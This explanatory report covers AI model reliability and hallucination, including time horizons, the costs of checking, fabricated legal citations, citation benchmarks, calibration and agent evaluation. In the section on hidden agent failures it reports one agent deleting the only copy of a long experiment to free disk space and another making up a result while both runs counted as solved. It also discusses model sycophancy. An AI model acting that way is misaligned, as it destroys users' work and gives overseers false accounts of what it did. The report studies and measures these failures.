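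METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the results. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone already working on it. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when METR judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

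In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that depends on judgement.

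### Do errors cluster at a few hard points?

The simple formula gives every step the same risk. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) objects mainly that most tokens carry almost no risk, because the text before them nearly determines them. Citing earlier work, it estimates that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and it argues that only some of these are hard. On this view, the exponent should be the number of hard decisions, which may grow much more slowly than the length of the text.

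Suppose a reply of 1,000 tokens contains ten hard decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other tokens are always right. The whole reply is correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. Spreading the same average risk evenly over all 1,000 tokens gives almost the same result, 61%. The difference appears when the reply gets longer. With an even spread, a reply twice as long is correct only 37% of the time. With the risk concentrated in hard decisions, the probability stays at 60% if the extra text adds none and falls to 36% if it adds ten more.

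The objection therefore depends on how quickly hard decisions accumulate, which varies between tasks. A long report may contain many routine sentences and few real choices. An agent may have to make another decision after every search result or error message. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that long tasks remain difficult when the number of hard decisions grows with length, and they say that nobody has tested their framework on agents.

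They also argue that errors fall into a few recurring types, each of which developers can target. A review they cite sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and the most common categories accounted for most of the failures. Some remedies work very well on the type of error they target. Letting a model run Python code raised its score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and most of the remaining errors were misunderstandings of the problem. Software that blocks every token that would break a required format eliminates formatting errors.

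Broad categories can make errors look more alike than they are. In one coding test, two types of error account for 86% of failures. One is the message Python gives when a program's output doesn't match the expected result, which can happen for many reasons. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that published categories are only a rough guide to the underlying causes. They also argue that no fixed set of remedies can cover every use of a model, so they limit their claim to a narrow setting, such as reviewing one kind of contract with the same tools and standards.

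The formula also assumes that errors are never corrected. If an agent has a 1% chance of error per step but finds and repairs nine errors in ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Voting can also reduce random errors. If three independent attempts at a step each have a 1% chance of error, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This helps explain how Meyerson and colleagues completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. Voting fails if the attempts share a systematic error. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't repeat an action in the real world, because it can't return to its starting situation.

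## Why are error-prone models useful, and how much do search and checks help?

A firm can profit from a model that is sometimes wrong if its errors are harmless or easy to find. Suppose a model answers 95% of the firm's questions correctly, each correct answer is worth 10 to the firm, and each unnoticed error costs it 300. If staff use every answer unchecked, the firm gains an average of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 per question from correct answers and loses 0.05 × 300 = 15 from errors, for a net loss of 5.5.

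Now suppose someone checks each answer at a cost of 2 and catches 90% of the errors. Undetected errors fall to 0.5% of answers and cost 1.5 per question, so the firm gains 9.5 − 1.5 − 2 = 6. The model is as unreliable as before, but using it now pays. In general,

gain per answer = *pb* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

- *p* is the share of answers that are correct, and *b* is the benefit of a correct one.
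- *d* is the share of errors that the check catches.
- *L* is the loss from an undetected error.
- *c* is the cost of checking one answer.

The formula assumes that a caught error causes no loss beyond the effort of checking, and the check never rejects a correct answer. In the table, only one number changes at a time.

| Case | Gain without a check | Gain with a check |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | −5.5 | 6 |
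| An undetected error costs 10, not 300 | 9 | 7.45 |
| A check costs 9, not 2 | −5.5 | −1 |
| The model is right 99% of the time | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The second row resembles asking for company name ideas, where a bad suggestion does little harm and formally checking each one would waste effort. In the third row, the firm is better off without the model. The same is true whenever a check costs more than 8, even though the model is right 19 times out of 20.

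### How the cost of checking varies between tasks

Developers can often check software quickly by running it. HalluHard, the test of cited claims described earlier, counts three kinds of coding hallucination: installing a package that doesn't exist, importing one, and calling a nonexistent function or passing an invented argument to a real one. Running the affected lines usually produces an error message within seconds. A program that runs but does the wrong thing is harder to catch, and tests find only the faults they cover, as the weak tests in SWE-bench showed.

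Formal proofs allow a stricter check. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. The proof has to be written in the assistant's formal language, which takes extra work, but readers then don't need to follow the argument. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, because the program will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

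If a check reliably identifies valid proofs, even a model that usually fails can be useful. Suppose the model finds a valid proof on 10% of attempts, and each attempt costs $0.20, including the check. It needs ten attempts on average, so a proof worth $10 costs $2. Repeated attempts help only if the failures vary between runs.

An expert who asks for a draft letter or summary would have had to think about the content anyway, and she can delete a wrong sentence without losing the rest. She can quickly check the parts she already knows about by reading the draft, but she has to look up an unfamiliar quotation or statistic like anyone else.

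Legal and medical claims can take much longer to check. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten HalluHard replies about academic research. The students had to understand the cited papers before judging whether the papers supported the claims, and the job took around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim and an hour per reply. A claim about a court's reasoning or the right dose for a patient may need similar reading. If checking takes as long as doing the work unaided, the model saves no time, and if the user skips the check, the first column of the table applies.

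### Why readers miss fluent errors

Readers often judge a writer's knowledge of a subject by the style and format of the text. Someone who has never studied law would have trouble inventing a citation with a suitable court, volume and page number, so a well-formed citation used to be some evidence that the writer had looked up a case. A language model can easily write a perfectly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. Spelling, grammar and tone don't help either, because they are equally good in right and wrong answers.

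Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied how people judge such answers in experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiments show that people rely on wording and that a model's usual wording misleads them, but they varied length and expressed certainty, so they don't isolate the effect of good prose.

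Expert readers miss fabrications too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports an audit by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. GPTZero examined the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. Reviewers seldom look up every reference, so they may have missed the fabrications mainly because they didn't check them. But a reference that looked wrong would have given them a reason to check.

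A related danger is that people check less carefully as a model improves, which can leave them worse off. In the firm's example, suppose accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, but the checker, seeing fewer errors, pays less attention and catches only half of them. Undetected errors then rise from 0.5% to 1.5% of answers, and the gain per answer falls from 6 to 3.2.

### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best-documented record of this kind of harm. The lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material that AI had hallucinated, usually fake citations. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

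Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 court decisions involving AI-faked cases as of the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The total therefore tripled in less than ten months.

Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type of hallucination in data up to December 2025. Misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Most decisions didn't identify the software. Those that did named general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the AI tools of the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis, and Grammarly, which many people use only for proofreading. A lawyer may therefore introduce a hallucination without asking a chatbot about the law.

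Other people bear part of the loss from unchecked errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York State's Supreme Court, who warned in a January ruling that such mistakes waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money. She added that they could damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. In the formula, a lawyer who skips a check saves *c*, but opponents and judges bear some of *L*. This may be one reason the problem continues. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the policy researcher Riana Pfefferkorn notes that it has persisted despite standing orders from courts, formal ethics opinions and training courses for lawyers.

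The database can't provide an error rate. It counts only decisions that discuss hallucinated material, so it misses fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge passed over without comment. It also depends on contributors to report cases, and Charlotin includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The growth in cases could reflect more use of AI, closer attention from judges or better reporting, as well as model errors. The database is strong evidence that hallucinations regularly reach courts without being caught first, though only weak evidence of any particular model's reliability.

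Checking that a case exists is quick, but reading it to see whether it supports the argument takes longer. Some courts now expect lawyers to do both. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule change requiring filings to verify that the legal authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to make these checks. The library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated at rates of 17–33% despite retrieving documents before answering.

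### How HalluHard tests cited claims

HalluHard tests the same two requirements, that a source exists and that it supports the claim, in longer conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues. Half of the research questions draw on papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half on niche papers with 5 to 30. One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that do a specialised networking job, which may lead a model that can name only three real ones to make up the rest.

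Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and a second language model, acting as the user, reads the exchange and asks a natural follow-up, then another. Every question outside coding comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The grading then works as follows:

1. A language model extracts separate, checkable claims from each reply, and the researchers sample five of them.
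2. An automatic judge searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds.
3. It downloads the relevant pages and PDF files and selects the passages closest to the claim.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and separately whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited domains, which gives at most 1,500 claims per domain for each model. For coding, they used all 200 questions and graded whole replies instead of individual claims, so one invented function makes a reply count as a hallucination. The average over the four domains therefore combines the share of claims that are hallucinated in three domains with the share of replies that contain a hallucination in coding.

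The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

| Domain | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
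| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The test is a good measure of whether a reader can rely on a model's citations, but it doesn't reliably show how often the underlying statements are wrong, because a true statement with the wrong citation fails. The rates without search therefore don't mean that most of what these models write is false. Without search, a model has to name a source from memory and attribute to it only what it contains, which few human experts could do.

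The judge also makes mistakes. On the claims that the two students checked by hand, it agreed with them 97.0% of the time about whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time about whether the content was supported. Some of its disagreements with the students concern hard cases, since the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts before they settled their differences. The judge still makes enough errors that differences of a few percentage points between models shouldn't carry much weight.

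### What search fixes

Search removes most errors on short questions with a single answer. On SimpleQA, where models without search often guess, GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% accuracy with search. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's entries are thought to contain errors.

On HalluHard's harder questions, search halved Opus's average hallucination rate. It removed two-thirds of Opus's hallucinations on medical guidelines, but Opus did slightly worse with search on coding, and GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse on law. Both declines are small enough to be chance. Testing only one of these combinations could give a misleading picture of search, so claims about whether it works should name the model and the task. Newer versions have since replaced both models, so the exact rates are dated.

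The results for research questions show which kind of failure search removes. This table's last column is the overall hallucination rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Content unsupported | Source real but content unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
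| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search eliminated most references to nonexistent sources for both models. It also halved the share of Opus's claims that cited a real source that didn't support them, but hardly changed that share for GPT-5.2-thinking. A reader who only checks that each reference exists would accept about 23 unsupported claims per 100 from Opus with search, and 46 from GPT-5.2-thinking.

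Fan and colleagues describe a subtle failure of this kind. A model cited a real paper, SimpleQA, and wrote that its test covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper emphasises that the reference answers should not change over time. The title, the authors and part of the description were right, so only someone who had read the paper would notice the error.

They suggest that this pattern comes from what is available online. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Search results often led to PDF files that the models couldn't open, so a model could find a real source without reading it. Opus's lower rate may also partly reflect its choice of easier sources. It cited encyclopedias and similar sources more often, while GPT cited more research papers, which are harder to open.

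Errors also carry over within a conversation. In the domains that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first reply reappeared in later ones. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found when models kept running totals. In coding, the rates fell in later turns, probably because those conversations moved from a broad request to a narrow one, such as fixing a single function. A user who spots an invented reference may do better to start a new conversation than to continue the old one.

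In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real but little-known ones. Models often declined the questions about invented works but tended to answer wrongly about the obscure real ones. This fits the account in which a familiar name can suppress a refusal, since an obscure work, unlike an imaginary one, leaves some trace in the training text. Users who test a chatbot with a made-up title therefore learn little about how it will handle a real but obscure one.

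### More reasoning, more claims

Letting a model reason longer before replying can reduce hallucinations, but it also tends to make replies longer and more detailed, and each extra claim can be wrong. The table gives results for HalluHard's legal questions without search. The last column is the rate multiplied by the number of claims in the sample.

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Different sources cited | Claims in sample | Hallucinated claims |
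|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 647 | 1,267 | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 798 | 1,449 | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 882 | 1,472 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 920 | 1,477 | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 734 | 1,184 | 547 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,073 | 1,454 | 651 |

For GPT-5.2, turning reasoning on made the largest difference, and increasing it further gave uneven results. For Opus, going from low to high effort barely changed the hallucination rate but increased the number of hallucinated claims in the sample by about a fifth. The true increase may be larger, because the sample includes at most five claims from each reply. A reader checking every claim would then have more to check and more errors to find.

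Reasoning made little difference for DeepSeek's models on this test. The reasoning version averaged 76.8% over the four domains and the ordinary version 75.8%. Reasoning can't supply the contents of a paper that the model never learned and can't open, but it can help the model detect gaps in its knowledge. On the short questions, GPT-5.2-thinking abstained more often than GPT-5.2.

### Automatic citation checkers

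Automatic checkers are attractive when checking a reply by hand takes an hour, and conferences have begun to use them. ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference, ran one on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK to measure how well such checkers work. It contains 2,526 references in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, nearly all of them machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Each of the others has one of 14 kinds of fault, from a placeholder author to an invented paper with realistic details. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real ones or asking language models to invent them, and added 108 hallucinated citations that audits had found in published papers.

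The first two columns of figures show how often some of the checkers caught a faulty reference and how often they flagged a genuine one. The last column is calculated for a bibliography in which 1% of the references are faulty. DOIs are the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers.

| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
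| DOI lookup only | 22% | 4% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 21% |

The low figures in the last column follow from how rare faulty references are. Among 10,000 references, 100 would be faulty, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 92 of them. It would also flag 16% of the other 9,900, or about 1,590 genuine references. Someone would have to look up nearly 1,700 references to find the 92. That is still much less work than looking up all 10,000, so the checker is useful for deciding which references to look up, but rejecting papers based only on its flags would be indefensible.

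False alarms also violate the assumption behind the formula at the start. If the firm's check rejected 41% of correct answers, as GPT-5.1 does with references, and the firm discarded every rejected answer, the gain per answer would fall from 6 to about 2.

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more faults but increased its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. Any one database can lack a genuine paper. Most of the models also flagged too many genuine papers published after their training data ended, because they treated not recognizing a paper as evidence that it was fabricated. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these errors, but mainly by making it abstain. Authors who cite the latest work are therefore the most exposed to false accusations.

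The best result came from a two-stage system in which a rule-based program, bibtex-updater, compares each reference with bibliographic databases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, and they treat its score as an upper bound instead of ranking it with the others.

The ranking of checkers also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. If a citation gives the wrong conference name for a real paper, some people would call that a hallucination and others a typing error. Excluding such cases changes which checker ranks first, and conferences haven't agreed on a definition.

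HALLMARK covers only the accuracy of references. Even a perfect reference checker would miss unsupported claims that cite real sources. On HalluHard's research questions, such claims make up most of the hallucinations that remain when a model can search.

### Hidden failures in agents

Checking an agent is harder than checking an answer, because a mistake can occur at any of hundreds of steps and the final result may still look fine. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents working on software repairs, computer tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first decision in each run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that led away from a solution.

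After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the error. A wrong step made the next step about 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, whereas the simple formula for long tasks assumes that errors are independent. Invalid actions, such as malformed commands, were the most common mistakes, but most of them resulted from earlier faults in reasoning or planning, so fixing the visible error may leave its cause in place.

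Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended largely on feedback from its environment. Agents repairing software often failed to detect their own mistakes but recovered anyway because error messages and test results exposed them. Agents operating a computer detected more of their mistakes but stayed stuck, with less useful feedback to work from. This supports the earlier point about easy checks, since coding is a good use of an unreliable model partly because the environment does much of the checking.

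Testing the final result can still overstate the benefit of an agent's work and miss the most serious harm it caused. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Weeks of computation were lost, but the run still counted as solved because the agent built the project. Another run counted as solved even though the agent made up a result instead of computing it.

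Rahman and colleagues then asked six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software repairs and 32.3% on computer tasks. Runs averaged around 30 steps, so this is much better than picking a step at random, but a supervisor who relied on these models would look at the wrong step most of the time. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed, though each tended either to flag good runs or to miss bad ones.

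After training on the annotators' labels, Scout, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, located first mistakes more accurately than all six. It also worked on biological data analysis, which its training had not included. When the researchers had an agent attempt each task several times and used Scout to pick the best attempt, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer tasks. The improvement was smaller on software repairs (75.6% to 78.0%) and biological data analysis (50.1% to 53.2%).

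This method needs several runs for every task, so checking takes more computation. Selection also happens only after the attempts have finished, so if an agent deletes files during a rejected attempt, they stay deleted unless each attempt worked on a disposable copy.

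## What should an evaluation measure?

Suppose three customer-service systems each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. One passes the other ten to staff, one gives ten wrong opening times, and one promises ten refunds that the company doesn't owe. All three are 90% accurate, so accuracy doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't show whether a system would fail on the same ten questions tomorrow, which was the difference between the two imaginary 90% models in the discussion of long tasks.

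An evaluation can separate these cases, but it needs several measures, and some require far more trials than people usually run.

### Stating the penalty for a wrong answer

Accuracy scoring rewards guessing because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" scoring, in which the tester writes the scoring rule into the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. The tester also instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above *t*.

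Under this rule, following the instruction also earns the most points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better only if its expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling the *pt* terms leaves *p* > *t*.

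The table rescores the earlier 100-question example, in which a model can answer 60 questions correctly and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. On average, the guesser gets 64 right and 36 wrong, while the abstainer gets 60 right and none wrong.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Guesser's score | Abstainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 28 | 60 |
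| 0.75 | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −260 | 60 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the guesser loses 3 points for each of its 36 wrong answers, so it scores 64 − 108 = −44. Guessing raises the score only when the threshold is below 0.1, the chance that a guess is right.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. AA-Omniscience's net score is the case where *t* = 0.5. Kalai and colleagues add that testers should tell the model the penalty, and should do so in the tests that developers already advertise, such as SWE-bench, instead of in a separate hallucination test that developers can ignore.

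### What changes when the model has the rule

A model's score can depend a lot on whether the prompt states the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first without scoring instructions and then with a statement that only right answers earn credit, so the models should make their best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
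| GPT-5-mini, none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini looks more knowledgeable than GPT-5-mini because it is more accurate. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without instructions came from abstaining more often. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every hundred, and only about 9% of those extra answers were right.

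Announcing a penalty in the prompt also raised scores, without any retraining. With a penalty of one point, Grok 4's average score per question rose from 0.02 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty to 0.22 when it did. GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46.

Kalai and colleagues then added the two-answer consistency check described earlier. The check had lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, but with the rule in the prompt it raised every score at every penalty they tried. The result at a penalty of zero is partly due to the experiment's design, because at that penalty they replaced the check with one that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

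This experiment shows that a developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to adopt the check. It doesn't show that models trained under such scoring would guess less, which is the most important claim. Three of the four researchers were working for OpenAI or had previously worked there, so a test by outsiders would be especially useful.

### Which penalty?

Kalai and colleagues accept that any penalty for wrong answers is arbitrary, but argue that it is still fair if the prompt states it. Errors differ in the harm they do. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little, whereas a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. An unstated penalty will favour a cautious model or a bold one depending on its size, but a single model can adapt to any stated penalty and do best under all of them.

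For a particular use, the costs determine the penalty. In the firm from the previous section, a right answer was worth 10 and an unnoticed error cost 300. One error cancels 30 right answers, so the penalty is 30 and the threshold is 30/31, or about 97%. If someone checks the answers and catches 90% of errors, the expected loss from a wrong answer falls to 30. The penalty is then 3 and the threshold is 75%, or 80% after allowing for the cost of the check.

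High penalties can also favour a useless system. At penalties of 3 and 9, a program that declined every question would have beaten all four models. Testers can guard against this by publishing the share of questions each model answered and by including a run without a penalty, in which declining everything earns the lowest possible score.

Stating a confidence threshold exposes a model's overconfidence but doesn't correct it. Kalai and colleagues call abstaining correctly at every threshold "behavioural calibration". A tester can measure it without asking the model for a probability.

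A more serious problem is that real users almost never state a threshold, so a model might learn to be careful only when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without stated rules can reveal this, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test. Their scoring also doesn't account for a reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1968", which may be more useful to a reader than a flat answer or a refusal.

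### Measuring stated confidence

Some systems give a probability with each answer, so users can decide which answers to trust. Whether this works depends on how well the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with one of three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 15 points |
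| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers: 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 10 percentage points. This model is overconfident, since its average stated confidence is 74% and only 64% of its answers are right.

An evaluation should measure discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that reported 64% for every answer would have a calibration error of zero but no discrimination. One measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. For the model in the table this is 67%, and chance would give 50%.

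The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so it can't gain by exaggerating. The model in the table scores 0.221, hardly better than the 0.230 it would get by reporting 64% every time.

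None of these measures shows how often a model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could give only wrong answers and have a calibration error of zero, if it reported 0% confidence in each. A model that was always right but always reported 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinated. Calibration is useful only if a person or program acts on the reported confidence.

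### Running each task several times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured several of these properties together in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files, and τ-bench simulates customers who ask an airline to change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times, with random sampling turned off where the model allowed it.

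One common measure of repeated runs is pass^*k*, the share of tasks that an agent completes on every one of *k* attempts. If an agent succeeds on task *i* with probability *pᵢ* and its runs are independent, pass^*k* is the average of *pᵢᵏ* over the tasks. Suppose an agent always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. Its pass^5 is 50%, but averaging its accuracy first and then raising it to the fifth power would incorrectly give 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

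Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure for consistency. For each task they take the share of successful runs, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)², then average over tasks. With five runs per task, five successes give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The measure should therefore be read alongside accuracy. Five runs is also a small sample, so an agent that tossed a fair coin on every run would average 0.2, not 0, because some tasks would have four or five matching results by chance.

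Consistency was low for all the models, even though many had become much more accurate. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suspect this is because larger models have more ways of approaching a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order.

Their overall reliability score rose only slightly over two years of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The score depends on several choices that others might not share. For example, it includes whether a model follows the same steps and uses the same amount of computation each time, which may matter to an auditor but not to someone who cares only about the result. The researchers call their choices subjective and recommend looking at the separate measures.

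### Rewording and altering the questions

Repeating a task with the same wording doesn't show whether an agent depends on that wording. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals. They also made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats and field names. Most models handled the tool failures and format changes well, but some did noticeably worse when instructions were paraphrased.

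A ratio of two averages can miss much instability. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, completing tasks 1 to 8 in their original wording and tasks 3 to 10 after rewording. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the ratio is 1, even though the result changed on four of the ten tasks. Counting the tasks whose result changed would reveal this instability.

One word can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow. Parikh asked each question neutrally and in a form that sought agreement, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Parikh also sought agreement with the other option in the same wording, so that a tendency to pick one name wouldn't distort the result.

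A general claim about sycophancy needs tests with more than one wording. In every family of models that Parikh followed over time, adding "right?" to a question made older models agree more often and newer ones less often. In OpenAI's GPT models, the effect went from 4 percentage points more agreement to 28 points less. But when Parikh replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. Someone who tried only "right?" would conclude that newer models are less sycophantic, while the Stanford retest found that they approve of users' preferences more often. Part of the contrast between "right?" and "maybe?" may come from meaning, since "maybe" weakens the statement the model is agreeing with.

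A good test includes paraphrases, which should leave the right answer unchanged, and edits that change it. A model that has memorised a question, or that follows its most familiar association, will often give the old answer to the edited version. Changing the word in the strawberry question or the numbers in a sum is enough to test for memorisation. Rabanser and colleagues recommend building tests that a program can vary, partly so that agents can't find the answers online.

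### Weighing costly errors

An error rate counts a wrong opening time and a wrongly cancelled flight as one failure each. To distinguish errors by severity, Rabanser and colleagues wrote rules for the airline agent, such as confirming a customer's identity and charging the right amount. A language model then read the full record of each run and rated the severity of any violation as low, medium or high, weighted 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Reading the full record matters because an agent can do harm on the way to a correct result, like the agent that deleted weeks of work and still passed its test.

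Newer models broke the rules less often, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models. These ratings depend on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong.

Multiplying the share of runs with a violation by the average severity gives a measure of risk, but the result can be misleadingly reassuring. If 2% of runs contain a violation, half of them low in severity and half high, the average severity is 0.625 and the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.625 = 0.9875, even though one run in a hundred does serious harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement that an agent must meet.

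### How many trials a rare error needs

Serious errors are often rare, and a test that finds none may only have been too short. If an agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

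| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
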